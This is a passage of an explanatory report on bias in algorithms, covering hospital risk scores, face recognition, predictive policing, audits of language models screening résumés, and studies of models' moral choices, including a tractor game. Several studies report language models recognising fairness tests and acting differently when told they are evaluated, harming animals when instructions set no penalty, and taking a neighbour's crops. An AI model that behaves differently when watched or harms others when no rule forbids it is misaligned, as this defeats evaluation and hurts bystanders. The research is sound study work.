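Both designs can miss serious bias. The invented hiring firm's model never saw an applicant's sex, but it rejected capable women who mentioned a women's college. An auditor who changed "Mary" to "Mark" but left the college in place would get two rejections and might conclude that the model was fair. Kusner and Loftus warn in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that few aspects of discrimination are as easy to test as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. An error comparison depends on the recorded outcome, so a biased system can pass if that outcome is a poor measure of what matters.

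### Cost in place of illness

This happened with a program that American health systems use to decide which patients get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to one such product: its inputs, its scores and the label it predicted. They also had the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

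Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the extra help, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify. Around that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anemia than white patients at the same score.

The software did not use race. It was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, and its predictions were roughly calibrated for both Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

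At the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare and distrust of doctors, and to discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a system that uses predicted spending to measure illness will underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if its predictions are accurate.

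To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The figure does not estimate what a corrected program would achieve, because the simulation exchanged patients in only one direction and used their actual illnesses, which no program can know in advance.

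A second experiment better shows the effect a different label can have. The researchers trained three new predictors on the same patients, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
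|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor is best at finding what its own label measures, and each is of some use for finding what the other labels measure. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This reduction was calculated from predictions on stored records, so it does not show how many more patients have since received help from a nurse.

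More cost data would not have helped, because the existing records were accurate. The hospital's files already contained a better label, but somebody had to decide to use it. There were reasons to choose cost. One purpose of these programs is to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used products, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. An insurer that cares only about spending could defend keeping the cost label, which is a fault only if the program is supposed to help the sickest people.

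Researchers have since tried to catch such mistakes earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares candidate labels using only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and picks the least biased. This could save a hospital a lot of work, but the method can only choose among the labels it is given.

### Faces missing from the sample

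A system can also have the right label but too few examples of some of the people it will be used on. In the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. It first used a dermatologists' scale of skin types to examine two collections of faces that researchers used for testing such software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other.

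They then built a collection better balanced by gender and skin type and ran the three programs on it. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

An unbalanced test can hide a failure of that size. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, and a program misclassifies 35% of them and 1% of everyone else, its overall error rate is 2.7%. Its makers can then advertise an accuracy above 97%.

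Those results are now out of date, and they concern guessing gender, which is a different task from recognizing a person. Face recognition software compares two photographs, scores their similarity and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can wrongly match two people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the accuracy of most of the algorithms it tested varied between demographic groups.

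The two errors have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height can catch very tall or short people at a bad angle, so a better camera may fix the problem. False positives vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and one possible reason is that the training images contained too few people from a group. To measure false positives, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match, then calculates the rate for each of 50 groups defined by sex, age and region of birth.

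Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the leading algorithms changed in NIST's September 2026 results for comparing pairs of photographs, but differences between groups persisted. For the related task of estimating someone's age, however, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes falling disparities among the newest algorithms in May 2026.

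The National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated the software British police use to search the Police National Database for faces resembling a suspect's. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the software's false positive rates at a lower threshold setting, meaning how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a wrong face. The rates were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

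Better engineering could apparently remove much of this bias. The software dated from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that its maker had since released several updates, which improved its results in NIST's tests. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. That finding is more reassuring if the test was large, because a small test can miss a real difference.

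Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A lower match threshold gives investigators more leads but also exposes more innocent people to suspicion. Better training images can reduce the number of false leads for each real one, but someone must still decide how many are acceptable.

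The harm from a mistaken match also depends on what officers do with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken match. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and surveillance footage showed that the carjacker was not.

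### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A program that tells police where to patrol can change its own future data, because officers record the offenses they see, and they see more where they patrol more often. The hospital's software differed in that scoring patients did not make them look healthier or sicker in their records.

In a hypothetical case, two neighborhoods have the same number of drug offenses. The police have ten patrols, and each records two offenses a week wherever it goes. Last week they sent six patrols to neighborhood A and four to neighborhood B, so the records show 12 offenses in A and 8 in B. If a program divides the patrols in proportion to the records, it will keep sending six to A and four to B, and the new records will always seem to confirm that A has more crime. If the program instead sends every patrol to the neighborhood with the most recorded crime, the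 police will record 20 offenses in A next week and none in B. A's share of all recorded offenses will rise from 60% to 80%, and a week later to 87%, although the two neighborhoods still have the same number of offenses.

Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this effect in *To predict and serve?*. They took the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crimes will occur, and gave it police records of drug offenses in Oakland, California, from 2010. They checked where it would have sent officers in 2011. For comparison, they used a national health survey to estimate where people in Oakland actually used drugs.

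By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But the algorithm concentrated on a few mostly Black and Latino neighborhoods where police had already made many drug arrests, and it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those offenses to its data. As a result, the algorithm kept selecting the same neighborhoods and predicted crime there with greater confidence.

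In *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, Isaac told Mic that crime-prediction products promise new insight but mostly validate what police already do. PredPol defended its algorithm by saying it did not use race, but the hospital's algorithm did not use race either.

The simulation shows that the loop can occur, but not how often it does. The 20% figure was an assumption, and drug offenses suit the argument especially well because people who buy drugs rarely report it to the police. Victims usually report burglaries themselves, so burglary records should depend less on patrols. Some critics objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

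The Markup (2021) pointed out that Lum and Isaac had not used any predictions that PredPol had given to police. It obtained some and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods. This finding makes their simulation more credible as an account of where the software sent officers. The feedback loop is still unmeasured, because nobody has an independent count of all the crime in those neighborhoods.

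Better data would help more in policing than in the hospital. A police department could survey residents about crime, or send some patrols to randomly chosen places and see what they find. It could also leave out of its data the offenses that officers discover mainly by looking for them. But even with a perfect map of drug use, a city would still have to decide whether to arrest people for it, and whether frequent patrols help or burden a neighborhood. Kusner and Loftus similarly argue that a more accurate model would not solve many of the ethical problems with predictive policing.

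### Language models that read résumés

Some employers screen job applicants with language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. These models are easy to audit because a researcher can send a model thousands of paired résumés in an afternoon, but the results of three audits from 2026 conflict on whom the models favor.

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to offer candidates a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their names were distinctively white or Black. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so its acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored white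 names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most of the later models favored women.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, by contrast, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that models estimated lower salaries for women. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate each candidate's salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the men in all ten combinations of model and role.

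Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. In 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups, they found no difference that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The age of the models explains part of this. OpenAI's models went from favoring white names in 2023 to slightly favoring Black names in 2024 and showing no clear preference in 2026. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers trained later models to avoid the earlier bias, overcorrected, and then came closer to neutral. Their explanation fits the dates, but they did not test it.

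The models' age cannot fully explain the difference, however. When Keita and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, act as a recruiter, it estimated an average of $899 more for the male version of a résumé, while no model from 2024 or later significantly favored men in the test by Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no decision about whom to interview, while Keita and colleagues asked for a salary estimate, which can be a forecast of what employers pay. Because employers tend to pay women less, a model could prefer women for interviews and still accurately predict that they will earn less.

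The audits also differed in what they varied. Keita and colleagues changed how the résumés described candidates as well as their names and pronouns. Female candidates were, for example, "understanding" people managers and male candidates "technical" leads, because people often describe women and men this way. In a follow-up with 300 of the résumés, they tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the estimate in every case they tested. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. Much of the gap therefore reflects how the résumés described people, which an audit that changed only names would miss. Whether this part of the gap is bias depends on whether a description such as "technical lead" is a stereotype or a qualification.

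Results also depend on the prompt. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. The models then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. In a study by Lukk, models deciding on charitable aid favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran followed up on Lukk's study and did not find that reversal in hiring, but they found that candidates gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking just by being listed first, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race.

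The models could also often recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four applications that differed only in name, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards about the request's purpose, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on a disguised version with candidates of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test unless the question suggested it.

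None of these audits followed a real applicant through a real employer's system, so their results are closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones. An employer that wants to know how its own screening works would have to test its model and prompt on applications like those it receives.

More information about the candidates would not remove a gap in scores between two résumés that are identical except for the name, since there is nothing more to learn about who is better qualified. The developers have to decide how a model should respond to a name. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair, but an employer with a different goal, making up for past discrimination, might tolerate a small preference for Black applicants.

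### Compared with the people they replace

Defenders of these systems can reply that people are biased too, so a flawed program may still be an improvement, and for hiring there is some evidence. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Gao and colleagues report that, within employers, the study found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favor of white names. By this measure, GPT-3.5-turbo was worse than the human recruiters. OpenAI's 2026 model was better, with a gap of 0.14 points that could easily be due to chance. One small Meta model favored Black names by 3 points, a larger gap than the recruiters'.

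This comparison is rough because a gap in percentage points matters more when few people succeed. In the 2004 experiment, only about 6.5% of applicants with Black names got a call, so a gap of 3.2 points was large. It would have mattered much less if half of all applicants had gotten a call.

A model less biased than the average recruiter could still do more harm if many employers use it. Suppose ten companies each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their recruiters decide independently, all ten will reject that person about once in a thousand times. If the companies all use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, all ten will reject the person half the time.

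Doctors at the hospital could correct the software. They saw the scores of patients above the 55th percentile, along with other information, and decided whom to enroll. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, so the doctors' decisions changed the share little. If the program had enrolled the patients ranked sickest by a predictor trained on chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

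Those doctors had already seen the biased scores, so their decisions do not show how they would have chosen without the scores. The result suggests that keeping a person in charge does little to correct a badly chosen label. Being "fairer than people" is also a low standard for the original software, because the same hospital could have had a fairer program by training it to predict something else.

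## Moral dilemmas put to language models

Someone might ask a chatbot whether to report a dishonest colleague or lend money to a brother who gambles, and the answer will usually sound sensible. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested such advice by giving models and people the same dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

### Advice against acting

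In the first of four studies, 285 people from a representative US sample answered 22 questions, as did GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Nine of the questions were about cooperation, such as whether to save water during a drought, and the models gave more altruistic answers to these than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices.

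In the moral dilemmas, the models showed omission bias, meaning they preferred harm caused by doing nothing to equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Their bias was stronger than people's, and they usually advised against acting. In Switch and Footbridge, acting always means killing someone, so a refusal could come from a rule against killing or from a general reluctance to act. Cheung and colleagues also used dilemmas in which acting broke no moral rule, and the models still leaned toward inaction.

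Their second study, with 474 new participants, tested the effect of wording. "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" ask for the same advice, so anyone who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. Most of the models, unlike people, were biased toward "no" with either wording. If a model answers "no" to each question 70% of the time, it will advise reporting the colleague in 30% of conversations when the user asks about reporting, and in 70% when the user asks about keeping quiet. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception. The third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

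In the fourth study, the researchers looked for the cause of the biases toward inaction and toward answering "no". Developers usually build a chatbot by training a model to predict text, then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behavior they want. The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. This is good evidence that chatbot training caused them in Llama 3.1, though other companies train their models differently.

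Fine-tuning often uses people's ratings of a model's answers as a proxy for good advice, much as the hospital's software used cost as a proxy for illness. A rater who sees one cautious answer at a time cannot tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the user had phrased the question differently. Maier told Dolan that developers therefore need to test for inconsistent answers directly, with methods from cognitive psychology.

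The bias toward "no" is a fault on any moral theory, because it makes a model contradict itself. Omission bias is harder to condemn. Thomson eventually concluded that the bystander may not throw the switch, and someone who agrees with her might think that most people are too willing to act. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that anyone who wants to remove cognitive biases from models must first decide which biases, if any, the models should have. It is also unclear how much harm either bias does, since Cheung and colleagues did not study whether users follow the models' advice.

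### The famous case and the disputed ones

Models showed none of this caution in the best-known dilemma. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 27 trolley cases. The cases came from a public collection on which people had cast more than 100 million votes. All 14 models pulled the lever in the original case, as did 73% of the human voters. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the model to act as an ethics expert and answer without evasion.

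All the models also chose to pull the lever when the person on the other track was "yourself", while only 38% of the voters did. A model has no body for the trolley to hit, so this answer is only weak evidence about self-sacrifice.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered with its reasoning mode on and again with it off or at its lowest setting. In reasoning mode, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. All five judged it permissible to pull the lever in Switch and labeled their reasoning utilitarian.

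Madur measured agreement among the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. When the models answered without reasoning, alpha was 0.78 across all 100 scenarios. They were unanimous on 79, but alpha was only 0.08 on the other 21. The disputed scenarios included versions of Footbridge, torture in a ticking-bomb case, and autonomous weapons.

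The figure of 0.08 makes the models sound more divided than they were. Five models form ten pairs. Six pairs agree if one model dissents, and four agree if the models split three to two. Madur selected the 21 scenarios because at least one model dissented, so none of them could have more than six agreeing pairs. The average was 5.4, which implies that about 15 scenarios had a lone dissenter and 6 had a three-to-two split. At least four of the five models therefore agreed on about 94 of the 100 scenarios.

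With reasoning on, the average for the disputed scenarios rose to 6.7 pairs. Selection may explain part of this rise, because scenarios chosen for unusual disagreement in one test tend to show less in the next. Four previously unanimous scenarios became disputed. Madur calls the improvement only suggestive.

Even unanimous answers are weak evidence that a verdict is correct, because the models may have learned it from the same sources. Textbooks and articles have discussed Switch for decades, and the training data of all five models almost certainly contain the usual answer. Madur acknowledges that the models may have memorized it.

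The models' explanations also warrant some caution. Turning reasoning on changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the ethical theory cited in 9% to 19%. A model could therefore give the same verdict as before but attribute it to a different theory.

### Scoring models against the public

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared models with people by putting crashes like those in the Moral Machine to 75 model configurations. They came from families such as GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and ranged from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each configuration judged 5,000 or 10,000 crashes. Takemoto then calculated how strongly each of the nine factors, such as age or status, affected its choices, and measured the distance from the human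 results:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ is the effect of the first factor on the model's choices, h₁ is its effect on people's choices, and so on for all nine factors. The distance would be zero if every factor affected the model's choices exactly as it affected people's.

Larger models' judgments were closer to the public's. The distance was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power of −0.10, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it by about 21%, and halving it would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models with extended reasoning were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

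How researchers present the options can distort such tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and that earlier conclusions about their moral judgments did not hold up. If labels sway small models more than large ones, that difference could explain part of Takemoto's trend.

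Even a reliable measure of distance would not show that the closer model was better. Suppose the public's choices favor people of high status with an effect of 0.3, and two models match the public on the other eight factors. If one model also copies the preference for high status and the other ignores status, their distances are 0 and 0.3. Yet when the Moral Machine's users could set a slider for status, they most often set it to make no difference. The first model therefore scores better for copying a preference that many of those users rejected, just as a model scored better on the invented hiring firm's tests for copying the firm's managers.

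Takemoto acknowledges that the public's average is not a universal moral standard and is based mostly on participants from Western countries. A model that matched Japanese users perfectly would differ somewhat from that average. Matching the public's preferences is useful for predicting what people would choose or finding out whether they would accept a rule. A developer who wants a model to choose well must first decide which of those preferences deserve to be copied.

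### Exchange rates between lives

The Moral Machine's website did not ask whether a life in one country is worth more than a life in another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, worked out what models' choices imply about this, using a method with four steps:

1. Describe two outcomes, ask the model which it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. Repeat the question with the order swapped, so that a habit of answering "A" cancels out.
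2. Give each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome over others.
3. For each country, fit a curve that relates utility to the number of lives, N.
4. Find the numbers of lives in two countries that have the same utility.

The second step treats each utility as slightly random, with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

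P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the S-shaped curve that Noothigattu and colleagues used in their voting system. The curve in the third step is

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The slope, a, measures how much the number of lives matters to the model's choices, and b is the utility of a single life. If two countries have the same slope, the number of lives in country Q that equals one life in country P is

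exchange rate = e^[(b for P − b for Q) / a]

By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny these preferences if asked directly.

A rate of ten to one need not reflect a strong preference. Suppose b is 0.5 higher for country P than for country Q, and each utility has a spread of 1. The model will choose one life in P over one life in Q about 64% of the time, whatever the slope. The exchange rate is about 1.6 if the slope is 1, but it rises to about 12 if the slope is 0.2, because the number of lives then has little effect on the model's choices. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that a model hardly distinguishes between saving one person and saving ten, which is a serious fault but not prejudice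 against a country.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such rates stay the same when a model is doing a writing task. They had five models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 50 that included deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, and animals saved. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each pair appeared as a bare question and as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. For instance, a model might have to choose between two outcomes to complete a news article.

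Broad rankings of the outcomes changed little, but the exchange rates changed a lot. Trhlik and colleagues defined an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, each measured relative to an outcome in which nothing changes. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The figure was 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of these pairs did not involve human lives. However, rankings of human lives were among the least stable, and the rate between a life and a large sum of money varied by a factor of about 1.9.

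Some of the changes would matter to anyone relying on these models. In six of the seven regions, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing one death when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay. It ranked below preventing one death in every region when the model was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or answering the bare question.

Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so their results don't show how its ten-to-one rate, which came from bare questions, would change in other contexts. Models whose answers shift with context can still be unfair. An auditor who asks bare questions could find equal treatment, while users who ask the same model for help with an essay get unequal treatment.

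### Who gets the last place

Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI’s Ethical Dilemmas*, had models choose one of three people rather than weigh numbers of lives. In two of the dilemmas, the model can take only one person into a car on a snowy night or a boat at sea. In the other two, it must throw one out of a sinking balloon or choose which one to hit with a car whose brakes have failed. The prompt describes the people only by traits such as age, gender, race, clothing, looks or disability, alone or in combination.

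Nine models gave 50,400 responses in all. The four closed models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The five with downloadable weights were Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3. Overall, the models tended to favor people described as Black, disabled, good-looking or modestly dressed, and to disfavor those described as "Yellow", non-disabled, unpleasant-looking or dressed in luxury. The models with downloadable weights favored Black, African, disabled and androgynous people more strongly than the closed models did.

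Xu and colleagues consider these traits irrelevant to the decisions. That seems right for looks and skin color, but a disabled person in the water may drown sooner. Saving that person first could be a response to need, but the prompts give too little information to tell.

The percentages can also exaggerate a preference, because they leave out refusals. Suppose a model declines to choose in 45 of 50 trials and picks the good-looking person in the other 5. It scores 100% for good looks, the same as a model that picked the good-looking person all 50 times. Xu and colleagues reported refusals separately and found that the models declined to choose more often when asked whom to harm.

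In the brake-failure dilemma, the models most often chose to hit the 8-year-old. This seems odd, because in the balloon dilemma they mostly threw out the 70-year-old. The Moral Machine's users strongly preferred to spare children. The models may have treated the two situations differently, or they may have misread the question about the car and named the person to save. Xu and colleagues used only one wording for each dilemma, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

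Better data about the three people would help only if it revealed a difference that mattered, such as who could swim. If there were no such difference, an impartial model would have to refuse to choose or choose at random. A developer who prefers one of those responses has to train the model to give it.

### Tractors, fuel and animals

All these tests record what models say they would choose. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model make choices during a game in which it manages two tractors that must bring in corn before a shift ends. An autopilot steers, but when a rock, a hay bale or an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model has to decide what to do. It can drive over an animal without using extra fuel, swerve around it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture, which takes much more. Driving over a rock uses 10 units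 and damages the tractor.

The tractors carry enough fuel to collect the whole harvest without hitting anything. All nine models avoided almost every rock, which suggests they understood the controls and the prices. Each model played 30 shifts with instructions that said the crew would be scored on morality, among other things, but didn't define it or mention animals. In another 30 shifts, the instructions left morality out. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal in its way.

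| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

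Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini have no reasoning mode, and mentioning morality made little or no difference to them. Sonnet 5's second set of shifts ran with its reasoning effectively off, so Brazilek and colleagues excluded it. Leaving morality out raised the rate above 84% in each of the six remaining models.

The models lost very little by sparing the animals. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested more of its own corn than any other model, an average of 5.7 crops out of 6, and killed only 3 animals in 30 shifts. About a fifth of the time, going around an animal took no extra fuel, yet some models still drove over it. When morality was not mentioned, DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned that "there's no downside to driving over the pig" because its instructions set no penalty for it.

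However, all the models took corn from a neighbor's field, and they took about as much whether or not the instructions mentioned morality. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game pauses with a question about an animal but never with one about theft.

The instructions also contained four lines about driving, left over from an earlier version of the game in which models steered the tractors themselves. The lines never mentioned animals, but when the researchers removed them, the rate fell from 17.8% to about 3% for Sonnet 5 and from 38.7% to about 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Filler of the same length about topics like the weather did not bring Gemini's rate back up, so the length of the instructions was not the cause. The order of the models in the middle of the table therefore depends partly on an editing mistake, but the contrast between the two columns is far too large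 to be explained by that mistake.

All nine models chose to drive over wild animals more often than farm animals. If the models had no preference, all nine would lean the same way in only about one in 256 such experiments. The models may have been protecting the family's property, or treating animals such as mice and opossums as pests.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Brazilek and colleagues contrast this with *Speciesism in AI*, a 2025 study by Jotautaitė, Caviola and others of what models say about animals. Models in that study tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not to other animals, whereas in HarvestBench they spared farm animals more often than wild ones. This difference is a reason not to predict a model's conduct from its opinions, but the results may not contradict each other. Models might associate a question about farmed animals with eating meat, while in the game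 a pig could be part of the family's livelihood. The two studies also grouped animals differently.

Tests of conduct can also give conflicting results. An earlier test by some of the same researchers measured whether models booking trips for travelers would avoid attractions that harm animals. Of the four models in both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the booking test and worst on the tractor game. The booking test required a model to notice a harm that nobody had pointed out, whereas the tractor game names the animal and states what would be lost by avoiding it.

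The game also may not reveal preferences in the way that real choices do. The models' reasoning often referred to a game or simulation, in which no real animal would be hurt. The experiment with mice had a similar weakness, because many of the students suspected that the shocks were fake. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19% to 10% when the researchers told it that the shift was an evaluation, and to 0.6% when they told it that the treatment of animals would affect the score. Its choices in the game thus depended heavily on what it had been told about the scoring, and a model driving a real tractor would not normally be scored on morality.

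Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether models follow a consistent policy in three other simulated jobs. In one, a model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions require it to wait for legal review, but the spill may spread in the meantime. At each of five levels of severity, the researchers wrote five versions of each situation that differed only in wording, and they ran each version 100 times. At the same severity, rewording changed how often a model took the action in question by up to 99 percentage points.

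Libert and colleagues tested nine models and found that none was consistent in all three jobs, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. Madur had found much more consistent answers. Given ten pairs of reworded scenarios, every model reached the same verdict on both versions in at least nine. But ten pairs is a small sample, and Madur asked for a moral judgment, while Libert and colleagues had the models decide whether to act.

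### From text games to vehicles

A model that spares pigs in HarvestBench might not spare them in a different game, let alone on a road. The game tells the model that there is a pig ahead and exactly what a swerve will cost. A self-driving vehicle has to work out from its sensors what is ahead and how a swerve might end. Its planner normally scores the possible paths and chooses one without using a language model.

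The results also apply only to the versions tested, most of which have newer successors. GPT-4o, whose choices implied the ten-to-one exchange rate, is much older than the GPT-5.6 models on the tractors, and the latest tractor runs date from September 2026. A company that wanted a language model to help control a vehicle would have to repeat such tests with its own model and its full operating instructions. The full instructions matter because four lines about driving changed one model's rate tenfold in HarvestBench.

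The time a model needs to reason is another obstacle. Driving a tractor with its reasoning mode off, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran over 94.3% of the animals in its way, even when its instructions mentioned morality, compared with 4.5% with reasoning on. The tractor does not move while the model reasons, but a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour would cover about 14 meters for every second of reasoning.

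## How a driverless car plans, in engineering studies and simulation

A car braking hard from 50 kilometers an hour can stop in about 12 meters, which is less than it would travel at that speed while a language model reasoned for one second. The software that plans a driverless car's path therefore has to work much faster. It makes many small choices in quick succession, and any choice between people has to result from these.

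### From sensor readings to a path

In the classic design, the car repeats the same five steps for as long as it is driving:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scan the surroundings.
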